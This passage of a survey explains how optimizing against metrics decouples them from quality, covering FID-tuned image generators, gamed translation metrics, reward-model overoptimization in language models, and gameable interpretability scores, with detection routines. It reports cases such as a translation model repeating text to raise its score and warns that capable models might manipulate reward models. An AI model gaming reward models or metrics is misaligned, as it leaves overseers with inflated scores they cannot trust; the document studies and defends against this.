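Years of selecting for FID have produced many ImageNet generators that score better (lower) than real validation photographs, which have an FID of 1.68. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the generated pictures are more like ImageNet photographs than other real ImageNet photographs are. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the generator RAE-XL scored 1.16 and BAR-L scored 1.01.

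Yang and colleagues found that people preferred real photographs to pictures from a generator with a better FID. They showed volunteers two grids of nine pictures from the same class and asked which had higher visual fidelity. In some trials, one grid contained real photographs and the other came from one of three generators. The generator that volunteers chose most often had an FID of 0.77, less than half the real photographs' score, but they chose the photographs more often. The study was small, with 17 people casting 2,929 votes, some of which compared generators with each other. Its result is consistent with how the generated pictures look, though, since they are visibly less realistic than the photographs.

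This is partly because FID compares only means and covariances, which a set of images can match without looking real. The generators also learned from the images that FID uses as its reference, an advantage the validation photographs don't have.

### How FID became a training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the *loss*. To do this, a program calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. We can calculate this gradient for every term in the FID formula, so in principle a generator could always have been trained on FID directly.

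Training a generator directly on FID was difficult because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, and calculating gradients through that many takes more compute than most researchers have. A typical training batch contains about 1,000 at most. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator on the FID of single batches of 1,024 images, its FID worsened from 3.31 to 3.84.

Their solution, which they call FD-loss, uses a large sample for the statistics and a small one for the gradients. They apply it to a generator that has already finished its ordinary training. Each step works as follows:

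1. The generator produces 1,024 images, and Inception extracts their features.
2. The program adds these features to a store of the 50,000 most recent ones and drops the oldest 1,024.
3. It calculates FID from the mean and covariance of the whole store.
4. It adjusts the generator to lower that FID. It treats the older features as fixed numbers, so only the 1,024 new images contribute gradients.

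A second version replaces the store with running averages, giving 99.9% of the weight to the old value and 0.1% to the new batch. It reached an FID of 0.81, slightly better than the 0.89 with the store.

A larger store isn't always better, because the oldest features come from an outdated version of the generator. With 500,000 stored features, FID still improved to 1.22, but the average of the six extractor ratios worsened from 13.70 to 17.67 (lower is better, and real validation photographs score 1).

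### Better FID, mixed results

Yang and colleagues tuned versions of the same small generator, pMF-B, with Inception and with each of four newer feature extractors. None of these versions was trained on CLIP, so the ratio in the CLIP column serves as a held-out metric.

| Extractor used for tuning | FID | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
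| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.64 | 19.66 | 8.46 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.19 | 6.63 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| *Real validation photographs* | *1.68* | *1.00* | *1.00* |

Tuning on Inception made the pictures look better than the original generator's, and the average improved along with FID. But FID fell by 76% and the CLIP ratio by only 10%, so most of the apparent gain didn't carry over to the held-out extractor. Yang and colleagues say the tuned generator's pictures don't necessarily look better than those from other generators with an FID between 1.0 and 1.5.

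The versions tuned on newer feature extractors produced objects with more convincing structure, even though three of them had a worse FID than the original generator. The CLIP ratio ranks the five tuned versions in exactly the opposite order from FID, so choosing by FID would have selected the version that ranks last by CLIP.

The average exaggerates some of these gains because it includes the extractor that each version was trained on. More than half of the SigLIP version's improvement on the average comes from the SigLIP ratio itself. CLIP is a fairer check, though it is related to SigLIP, since both were trained to match images with text. But the version tuned on MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of images, also did well on CLIP, so the pattern doesn't depend on the similarity between CLIP and SigLIP. There are no human ratings of these versions. Yang and colleagues compared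 them by looking at samples, and their human study used generators trained on three extractors at once.

Another generator, JiT-B, normally builds an image in 50 steps, and Yang and colleagues used FD-loss to reduce this to one. With Inception as the extractor, FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but the average worsened from 15.65 to 22.48. The same happened with two larger versions of JiT, though less severely.

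Producing a picture in one step is much harder than in many. Without tuning, one of the larger versions had an FID of 292 in one step, and its pictures made no sense. After tuning, its pictures were recognizable, which is a real achievement given how much computation the method saves. But the one-step JiT-B is nearly five times better than the original by FID, and the other measurements don't support that.

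Yang and colleagues also tested how far they could push the scores. They trained pMF-B on Inception-based scores at 100 times the usual learning rate, so each step changed the network much more. Its Inception Score reached 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and its FID was 2.09, still well below the original 3.31. But the pictures had obvious artifacts and unnatural colors, and the average rose to 50.66. Salimans and colleagues had warned of this failure in 2016.

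### Adding noise to lower FID

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, found a simpler way to lower FID without improving the pictures. They kept the generator pMF-B fixed and trained a single noise pattern, added to every picture it produced, solely to lower FID. The pattern left visible, fine-grained artifacts, but FID fell from 3.31 to 2.56. That is slightly lower than the 2.72 scored by a version of pMF more than three times as large.

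An ordinary generator is unlikely to produce such a pattern by chance, but every step of training on FID moves a generator toward whatever lowers the score.

Gao and colleagues observed this during training and call it *Fréchet hacking*. They tuned JiT-B on Inception features, and between training steps 50,000 and 75,000 the Inception ratio improved by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio worsened by 8.5%. In the earlier JiT-B result, the change from 50 generation steps to one could have explained the worse average. Here the generator was already producing pictures in one step, so the continued tuning must have caused the two ratios to diverge. As a remedy, Gao and colleagues add a feature extractor that keeps learning during training.

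### A test of usefulness

These comparisons all rely on other metrics or on how pictures look. In *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss*, Marshall, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether the pictures were useful. They generated artificial scans of livers with tumors, added them to the training data of a network that outlines tumors, and tested that network on real scans. The table shows how well its outlines overlapped with the correct ones, where 100 is a perfect match.

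| Artificial scans in the training data | First liver data set | Second liver data set |
|---|---|---|
| From the untuned generator | 46.9 | 60.9 |
| Tuned on Inception | 44.5 | 55.8 |
| Tuned on an Inception network trained on medical scans | 47.2 | 52.4 |
| Tuned on MedDINOv3, trained on abdominal CT scans | 52.3 | 64.5 |

Tuning on ordinary Inception features gave lower scores than no tuning. Marshall and colleagues don't report either drop as statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that this tuning didn't help. Tuning on MedDINOv3 features produced significant gains on both data sets, but these may be somewhat overstated because the researchers seem to have chosen the extractor by comparing these same results.

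Medical training data alone does not make an extractor suitable. The Inception network trained on medical scans barely helped on the first data set and had the lowest score on the second. A team reading a description of the extractor before tuning a generator would have had little reason to expect these results, and would have discovered them only by testing the generated scans on their intended task.

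## Why agreement fails under optimization and how to limit the damage

Some of the gap between a metric and human judgment is statistical and would appear even if the metric's errors were purely random. Such a metric agrees with people less well among good systems than among all systems, and it overstates the quality of whatever is selected for scoring well. Neither effect makes the output worse. Quality falls only if the metric has errors that tuning can exploit.

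### Comparing only good systems

Researchers often check a metric on systems of very different quality, and then use it to choose among the best. Suppose that a system's score is its true quality plus a random error, and that the error has the same spread for every system and doesn't depend on quality. If the correlation is r across all systems, and quality varies only u times as much within a smaller group, the correlation within that group is:

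r′ = u × r ÷ √(u² × r² + 1 − r²)

With r = 0.90 and u = 0.3, this gives a correlation within the group of 0.27 ÷ √(0.0729 + 0.19), or 0.53. The metric's errors are as large within the group as across all systems, but the differences in quality are smaller. The errors are about half as large as the quality differences across all systems, and 1.6 times as large within the group. If quality and the errors both follow bell curves, the metric orders 86% of pairs correctly across all systems and 68% within the group.

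Real metrics show a similar drop. Pombal and colleagues examined Tower-v2, a translation system that used COMET to choose its outputs for WMT's 2024 evaluation. Several learned metrics had a soft pairwise accuracy of about 0.82 when they compared Tower-v2 with all the other systems, but most of these metrics fell to about 0.65 when they compared it only with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A score of 0.5 is uninformative.

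The formula assumes that a metric's errors are as large on good systems as on weaker ones. If they are smaller on good systems, agreement drops less than the formula predicts. A metric trained mostly on ratings of older, weaker systems may well make larger errors on good ones, and its agreement would then drop more than predicted.

### Selecting on random error

The output with the highest score usually has both good quality and an error in its favor. Suppose a metric and quality have a correlation of 0.5, both follow bell curves, and we measure both in standard deviations from the mean. If we pick the best of 10 outputs by the metric, its score is on average 1.54 above the mean, but its quality is only 0.77 above. The best of 1,000 is on average 3.24 above the mean on the metric and 1.62 above in quality.

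The metric therefore exaggerates the gain, and the exaggeration grows with the number of outputs compared, but quality keeps rising too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent errors when quality and errors both follow bell curves:

Expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

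The last fraction is always positive, so a higher score predicts higher quality. A team that knows the fraction can discount its scores accordingly.

### What makes quality fall

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 has a fault that raises its score. Its quality is 3 standard deviations below average, but its score is 10 standard deviations above. The other outputs are unchanged.

| Outputs compared | Quality of the pick, random errors only | Chance that the pick is faulty | Average quality of the pick, with faulty outputs |
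|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 1% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 63% | −1.30 |

Quality rises at first and then collapses, although the metric's formula never changes. A check of 200 random outputs would probably have given no warning, because there is an 82% chance that none of them would be faulty.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a more general version. When errors follow a bell curve, they find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When huge errors are more common than outstanding quality, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

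Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a metric can fail as a target:

- *Regressional*: the metric is an imperfect measure of the goal, so selection partly rewards error. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best.
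- *Extremal*: the metric tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe a network that learns from ordinary answers that longer is better, and goes on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.
- *Causal*: the metric and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other. Good summaries tend to share words with the reference, but adding those words to a bad summary doesn't make it good.
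- *Adversarial*: somebody with a different goal games the metric, as a company might to win a public ranking.

Real cases often fit more than one of these types. A translation model that writes everything twice to raise its MetricX score is an extremal failure, since ordinary systems don't produce such text. It also looks adversarial if we treat the model as an agent, though nothing suggests that it was trying to deceive anyone. The remedy depends on whether the failure is regressional. If it is, discounting the score fixes it. In the other three cases, the old relation between score and quality no longer holds, so people have to judge the new outputs.

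### How the fall looks in practice

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the whole curve for *reward models*, the networks that learn to predict which of two answers people prefer. Thousands of human judgments at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the large one.

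They optimized in two ways, by picking the best of n answers and by reinforcement learning. As a measure of how far this moved the language model from its starting point, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence between its new and original outputs. For the best of 1,000 answers, d is about 2.4, and for the best of 60,000 it is about 3.2. The large model's score followed these curves:

Best of n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

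Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later falls. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

Random error can't explain a fall, so the researchers attribute the β term mainly to extremal failure. The term shrank as the small reward models got larger. More training data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalizing the language model for moving away from its starting point, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping training early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

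They also estimated the value of collecting fresh judgments during reinforcement learning and retraining the reward model on them. If α and β stay the same in every round, splitting the same distance into k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the gain. This estimate comes from the fitted curve, not an experiment, but it supports the common practice of updating a reward model as the system changes.

A newer study asks how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

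√(the smaller of ln M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the starting model. Their theory treats the task as picking the best of many independent draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, much like the selection arithmetic above.

For their smallest reward model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The square root fit better than ln M for the larger reward models. Each tenfold increase in data therefore raises that gain by slightly less than the one before. The number of answers worth comparing also depends on the data. Once K exceeds ln M, more optimization adds risk without increasing the best achievable gain, so a team with few comparisons should stop early.

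Both studies use a network as the judge, which makes the measurements affordable but hides any faults that the judge and the reward models share. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they advised caution in extrapolating the curves. That advice matters more now because current models are far more capable.

### Scoring with a metric that played no part in tuning

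A held-out metric works well as a check if its errors are unrelated to those of the metric used for tuning. Suppose that both metrics correlate with quality at 0.5 and have nothing else in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.25. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 outputs by the first metric will on average score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on that metric. Its quality will be higher by 0.5 × 3.24, or 1.62 standard deviations, and its score on the second metric by 0.25 × 3.24, or 0.81, which is the increase that a real quality gain of 1.62 should produce.

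If the metrics also share errors and correlate at 0.75, the second rises by 2.43 for the same gain in quality. Anyone relying on it would overestimate that gain by a factor of three. Pombal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.75 between COMET and BLEURT on single translations. We don't know that either correlates with quality at exactly 0.5, so the threefold figure is only an illustration, but it shows why switching from one learned metric to another can achieve so little.

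Tower-v2 used COMET to pick its translations, but evaluating it with a different learned metric did not help. COMET still ranked it against other systems slightly more accurately (0.828) than MetricX (0.822) or XCOMET (0.820) did. The character-based metric chrF, which has a very different design, scored only 0.596, and 0.456 when the comparison was limited to the best systems. A crude metric like chrF is therefore more useful for flagging possible problems than for ranking systems. When it falls while the learned metrics rise, someone should read the translations.

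### Correcting inflated scores

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated metric with MintAdjust, a method that needs no human judgments. They took translations that no metric had influenced and trained a program to predict each one's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. For a system tuned to COMET, they used the predicted score in place of the real one. If tuning has raised COMET more than the other metrics, the predicted score is lower than the real score.

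MintAdjust's improvement over COMET was small. It matched COMET's 0.828 across all pairs with Tower-v2 and scored 0.685 among the best systems, compared with COMET's 0.678. A version that used only reference-based metrics and was trained on all the other systems' translations reached 0.866 across all pairs. That result is more promising, but this version was the best of many tested on the same data, so its score probably overstates what a new user would get.

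Tuning to COMET also inflates the related metrics that MintAdjust uses as inputs, which weakens the method. Pombal and colleagues hope that the metrics' biases will dilute one another, which is reasonable if the biases really differ. The method also requires knowing which metric a team tuned to, and a company may not disclose that.

### Using several feature extractors, or one that adapts

For images, the six-extractor average from Yang and colleagues is harder to exploit than FID alone. They also tuned generators on three extractors at once (SigLIP, Inception and MAE). In all three families tested, volunteers preferred the tuned generators' pictures to the untuned generators' pictures.

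But an average becomes less trustworthy once people tune to part of it. For the generator JiT-B, the average over all six extractors fell by 65%, while the average over the three not used in tuning fell by 44%. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their average as a "north star" or a replacement for human evaluation. An average also can't cancel an error shared by all the metrics in it, which is probably why WMT's combined 2025 ranking placed Tencent's system too high.

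In *AdvFD*, Gao and colleagues counter Fréchet hacking by alternately training the generator and an adaptive feature extractor. In each round, they first update the generator to reduce the Fréchet distance between its images and real ones, measured with the three fixed extractors and the adaptive one. They then update the adaptive extractor to increase that distance, which tends to expose any remaining differences. A GAN works similarly, except that its second network gives each image a single score.

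The new extractor can increase the distance just by scaling up its features. Multiplying them all by 10 makes the distance 100 times larger without revealing any new difference between the images. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have an average of 0 and a standard spread. Without this step, training became unstable and JiT-B's FID rose to 10.69.

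The table shows the average ratio for the three extractors not used in tuning. Lower is better, and real validation photographs score 1. The untuned JiT generators use many steps per picture, while all the tuned ones use one.

| Generator | Untuned | Tuned on three fixed extractors | Adaptive extractor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| JiT-B | 15.06 | 8.45 | 6.03 |
| JiT-L | 10.27 | 5.46 | 3.20 |
| JiT-H | 9.07 | 4.44 | 2.93 |
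| pMF-H | 6.09 | 2.69 | 2.50 |

The adaptive extractor helped JiT a lot and pMF-H a little. When Gao and colleagues added the same extra network but kept it fixed, JiT-B's scores got worse, so the adaptation seems to matter. But their evidence is mainly other Fréchet distances and sample pictures. Even the best of these generators still scores well short of real photographs.

### Harder test sets

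A harder test can spread good systems apart again. In the range example, if harder texts double the spread of quality within the group from 0.3 to 0.6 and the metric's errors stay the same size, the correlation rises from 0.53 to 0.78. If the errors also double, the correlation stays at 0.53. Larger errors are a real risk for learned metrics, which may never have seen such texts in training, and may have contributed to their poor results at WMT25.

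Harder tests therefore work best together with human judges. For 2026, WMT (2026) added instructions to the texts, such as using a formal voice, following a glossary or producing valid JSON, and announced that ignoring them would count as a translation error. Good systems can now also differ in how well they follow instructions. But a team can still tune its system to a metric that doesn't measure this.

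### Having people check a sample

People can judge a few hundred outputs even when they can't judge all of them. In the example with faulty outputs, a random sample of 200 would probably contain no faulty ones. If each output is instead the highest-scoring of 1,000, 63% are faulty, and a person who reads five has a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty output. Human checks are therefore much more informative after tuning than before, when the fault that the tuning exploits is still rare.

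Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine a small human sample with metric scores for everything else. To estimate how far system A leads system B, they calculate:

Estimated lead = λ × metric lead on the unjudged outputs + average of (human lead − λ × metric lead) on the judged outputs

Suppose λ is 1 and both kinds of score run from 0 to 100. On the unjudged outputs, A leads by 4 points on the metric. On the judged outputs, A leads by 5 points on the metric but by only 2 in the human scores. The estimated lead is 4 + (2 − 5), or 1 point. The human scores correct the metric's bias, and the metric scores reduce the noise from the small human sample. If the judged outputs are a random sample, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the metric is.

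The share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation, across single outputs, between one system's lead over another in human scores and its lead in metric scores. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25%, so 150 judgments are enough where 200 would otherwise be needed, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. Tuning systems to a metric tends to weaken this correlation, so the metric probably saves the least work on those systems. The method also can't correct mistakes that the judges share.

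The time and effort human evaluation takes are a weaker reason to skip it than it may seem. In *Pearmut*, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) report that 55 of 82 translation papers from leading 2025 conferences included no human evaluation. They blame this partly on awkward software and offer a simpler tool. Five researchers took an average of 11 minutes to set up a small test with it, compared with 19 to 25 minutes for four other tools, and a few could not finish the setup with some of those tools. In a second test, ten bilingual speakers annotated 540 translations in sessions of about an hour each. At that pace, one person could judge 200 translations from each of two systems in a working day.

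### WMT's new rules for 2026

WMT has gone furthest in reducing its reliance on metrics for decisions. In March 2026 the organizer Tom Kocmi announced that people would evaluate every system, with "no downsampling using automatic metrics" (*WMT26 General MT shared task*). The organizers also decided not to release preliminary automatic results.

This means teams can no longer earn a place in the human evaluation or an early headline by tuning their systems to the metrics. People also now judge the systems that a metric would have rejected, which fills a gap in the evidence on the metrics themselves.

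To make this feasible, the organizers planned *dynamic sampling*, which decides during the evaluation which outputs people see next. One version of Zouhar and Kocmi's tool collects most judgments for the systems that are doing best so far. A system that scores poorly early on by chance may therefore receive fewer judgments, making its final score less certain. The rules also let the organizers leave out obviously broken systems and, if there are very many entries, the weakest of those that exceed WMT's limits on size and openness. The task description doesn't specify how they would identify either group, so metrics could still influence those choices.

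Few research teams can have people judge every output, and none can do so after every change to a system. Most still need a quick way to decide when to ask for human judgments.

### Spotting decoupling early

The following routine costs little compared with training a system:

1. Before tuning, save a copy of the system and set aside a few hundred random inputs that play no part in tuning.
2. Choose a held-out metric with a different design or different training data. Using systems that nobody has tuned to either metric, measure how much it normally rises when the main metric rises by one point.
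3. At regular intervals during tuning, record both metrics along with simple facts that a program can count. For translations, these include length, language, repeated text and passages copied from the source.
4. Watch the ratio between the two gains. If the held-out metric normally rises by half a point for each point on the main one and now rises by a tenth, stop and investigate, even though both are still improving. In the run where Gao and colleagues observed Fréchet hacking, the held-out CLIP ratio was already getting worse, so this check would have caught it.
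5. Read the highest-scoring outputs and those on which the metrics disagree most. Exploited faults are most likely to show up there.
6. Have people compare the tuned system with the saved copy on a random sample of the reserved inputs, without knowing which is which. Do this at least once before release even if nothing looks wrong, because two metrics with the same blind spot will raise no alarm.
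7. If people see no improvement, go back to the last version they preferred. Repair the metric or collect new judgments before tuning further, and then repeat the human comparison, since a repaired metric can have new faults.

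## Choosing and testing metrics for interpretability

An explanation of a neural network is hard to check just by reading it, because we don't already know what the network computed.

### Three qualities of an explanation

*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a skin cancer detector that may really be responding to surgical markings. Suppose it is, and an engineer asks for an explanation. A heat map centered on the mole would be easy to follow but false, while a printout of the network's weights would be accurate but impossible to follow. A heat map centered on the markings would be clear and accurate, and also useful, because the engineer would know which photographs to replace.

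An explanation can therefore be easy to follow, *faithful* (it matches what the model really computes) or useful for a task, and a metric can track one of these qualities while missing the others. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as being able to explain something in terms that people understand, which stresses the first quality. They sort evaluations into three levels:

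- *Application-grounded* tests use real people and real tasks. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of an explanation while researchers count their errors. An important comparison is how much explanations written by people would have helped.
- *Human-grounded* tests use real people and simplified tasks. A person might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an input and an explanation.
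- *Functionally grounded* tests use no people. A formula stands in for the quality of the explanation.

Asking people to choose between two explanations mostly tests whether they can follow the explanations, since a false heat map might look just as convincing as a true one. Asking them to predict the model's output is a better test of faithfulness, because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions, at least on inputs where it disagrees with the true one.

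Doshi-Velez and Kim consider formulas most appropriate after tests with people have validated that kind of explanation. Interpretability researchers have mostly not followed this order. All the experiments in the rest of this section are functionally grounded, and none measures whether an explanation helped anyone do a task.

### Highlighting the input

An *input attribution* scores each word of a text, or each pixel of a picture, by how much it contributed to the model's output. The simplest method, occlusion, deletes one word at a time and records how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word or pixel. LIME fits a linear formula to the model's behavior on variations of the input, and SHAP averages a word's effect over many partial versions of the text.

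Two common metrics test whether the highlighted words really matter to the model:

Comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

Sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency. Suppose that a model is 90% confident that "a slow but brilliant film" is a positive review:

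| Highlighted word | Confidence without it | Confidence on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| film | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Both metrics correctly favor "brilliant". In practice, researchers highlight several words and average the scores over different numbers of highlighted words. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem* paper, for instance, keeps between 5% and 50% of a text when it calculates sufficiency.

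That paper, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), is named after a weakness of both metrics. The model has probably never seen a text like "a slow but film", so its confidence may drop because the text is strange rather than because an important word is missing. One remedy is to train the model on texts with random gaps, but this produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to audit an existing one.

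### Searching for the best score

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, we could skip methods like LIME and search for the highlights that score best. Zhou and Shah ran such a search for a model that classifies film reviews. Their program ranks the words of a review from most to least important. It starts with every possible choice for the most important word, extends each partial ranking one word at a time, and keeps the 100 best rankings at each step.

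Goodhart's law suggests that such explanations should do well on the two metrics and badly on everything else. Zhou and Shah tested this by planting a known mechanism. They gave the reviews random labels, so that the original wording no longer predicted anything, and then changed each text to match its new label. In one version they inserted a sentence such as "I like this movie". In another they replaced every "a", "an" and "the" with "a" for one label and "the" for the other. A model trained on these texts has to rely on the planted words to do well. The last two columns show the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top.

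| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Inserted sentences found | Replaced words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 67% | 60% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 72% | 63% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 61% | 65% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 70% | 50% |
| Random highlights | 0.218 | 0.212 | 25% | 27% |

The search beat every other method on both target metrics and was no slower than LIME. It still found the planted words about as well as LIME and SHAP did. When only one of the two labels had an inserted sentence, it found 92% of them, more than any other method. It also did well on most of the other metrics that Zhou and Shah tried. The exception was a metric that ranked random highlights first, a result they traced to a flaw in the metric.

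Goodhart's law therefore had little effect here. But the table also shows that the scores track the truth only loosely. The gradient method had by far the worst comprehensiveness of the real methods, yet it found more of the inserted words than the search did. The metrics are also poorly suited to the replaced words, because deleting "the" from a review doesn't turn it into "a". The experiment shows that optimizing these scores can be safe, but it covers only one model and one kind of text, so the result may not hold for others.

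Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, got the opposite result by changing the model instead of the explanation. They added a detector that recognizes whether a text is complete, contains only the highlighted words, or has had those words removed. Complete texts still go to the original model. For the other two kinds, a program sets the confidence to whatever gives the best score.

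On film reviews, this raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention-based highlights. The model's predictions on ordinary reviews did not change, and neither did the explanations. Random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without this change.

A company that reports scores for its own model could add such a detector deliberately, and training a model to raise the scores might have a similar effect. Together, the two studies suggest freezing the model, as a precaution, before anyone starts to optimize its explanations.

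Another metric, EVAL-X, was meant to prevent cheating by having a separate network guess the label from the highlighted words. Hsia and colleagues got the best possible scores on it with highlights that merely encode the answer. For example, a program could highlight a period in every positive review and a comma in every negative one.

### Testing explanations on randomized networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that needs no quality score. A *saliency map* is an input attribution for an image. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers, including Inception v3, with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the input. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize,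 and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisp outlines, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

Some of the other results depended on how the researchers measured similarity. With integrated gradients, another common method, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized many layers. But the map also marks each pixel as counting for or against the prediction, and those signs almost immediately became unrelated to the original ones, which a person looking at the picture would easily have missed.

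*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends the methods that failed the sanity check. When a picture contains a single object, any map that follows edges will highlight that object, even if the network has learned nothing. The study combined several objects in one picture and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the answer, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. On this evidence, the sanity check gives no reason to prefer plain gradients to Guided Backpropagation.

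The reply shows that the first result depended on the task, but it doesn't make the original pictures more informative. An engineer who applies Guided Backpropagation to a photograph of one bird still can't tell from the map whether the network learned about birds. The combined pictures are also the stronger test, because the researchers knew which object each network had to use, and a map that differs from a random network's can still be wrong.

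### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

Attributions describe the input, so many researchers use *sparse autoencoders* (SAEs) to describe what happens inside a language model. At each layer, the model represents a piece of text as a list of a few thousand numbers, called its activity. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. SAEs are based on the hypothesis that the activity is a sum of a few *features* from a very large collection, where each feature is a direction that stands for one concept.

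An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns the activity into a much longer list of numbers, called *latents*, nearly all of which are 0. The decoder rebuilds the activity from the latents that are active. Training minimizes

Loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × a penalty for active latents

where λ sets how strongly training favors few active latents. Researchers hope that each latent then corresponds to one feature, but nothing in the formula requires this.

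Three kinds of score have been standard. *Sparsity* is the average number of active latents. *Reconstruction* measures how much of the activity survives. One version, called loss recovered, puts the rebuilt activity back into the model and measures how well the model still predicts the next word:

Loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with rebuilt activity) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

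Suppose the model's prediction loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 with the rebuilt activity, and rises to 10.0 when zeros replace the activity. The score is (10.0 − 2.4) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0), or 0.95. This looks excellent even though the rebuilt activity raised the loss by a fifth, because the score compares that increase with the much larger one caused by zeros.

The third kind is the *automated explanation score*. One language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description, such as "words for animals". A language model then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. A common test set has 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random ones. Suppose the latent responds only to dogs. The description "animals" gives the right prediction for all 50 dog texts, and if two of the random texts mention cats, it gets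 only those two wrong and scores 98%. If the researchers had instead made 25 of those 50 random texts about cats, it would have scored 75%. Testing on random texts therefore barely penalizes a description that is much too broad.

### SAEBench and its audit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well with few active latents and still not give a meaningful result. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited latents could give every possible activation its own latent. It would then reconstruct perfectly with one active latent at a time but explain nothing. To test SAEs more broadly, *SAEBench* applies eight evaluations to over 200 SAEs covering seven designs.

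Some of the evaluations are closer to what a user might want:

- *Sparse probing* tests whether one latent, or a handful, is enough to recognize a known concept such as a language or a profession.
- *RAVEL* tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still expects Parisians to speak French.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, in which, say, all doctors are men. It measures how far switching off the latents for gender repairs the classifier.
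- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) switches off the latents for one class and checks that recognition suffers for that class only.

Karvonen and colleagues found that better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on other evaluations. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at the same time, were slightly worse than leading designs at reconstruction but did best on five of the eight evaluations at typical sparsity. Increasing the dictionary size from about 4,000 latents to 65,000 generally improved reconstruction and automated explanation scores, but in most designs it worsened *absorption*, a fault in which a latent for "starts with S" fails to activate on some of those words for no apparent reason.

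These evaluations are also proxies, and two of them turned out to be poor. David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of its metrics a year later in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin repeated each evaluation of one SAE five times with different random seeds, tracked scores during training, and tested three of the metrics on artificial data.

The artificial data contained 16,384 known features, so Chanin could calculate how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them. The last column of the table compares each metric's ranking of the SAEs with how well they actually recovered the features. The column before it shows how far apart two single measurements must be before we can trust the difference.

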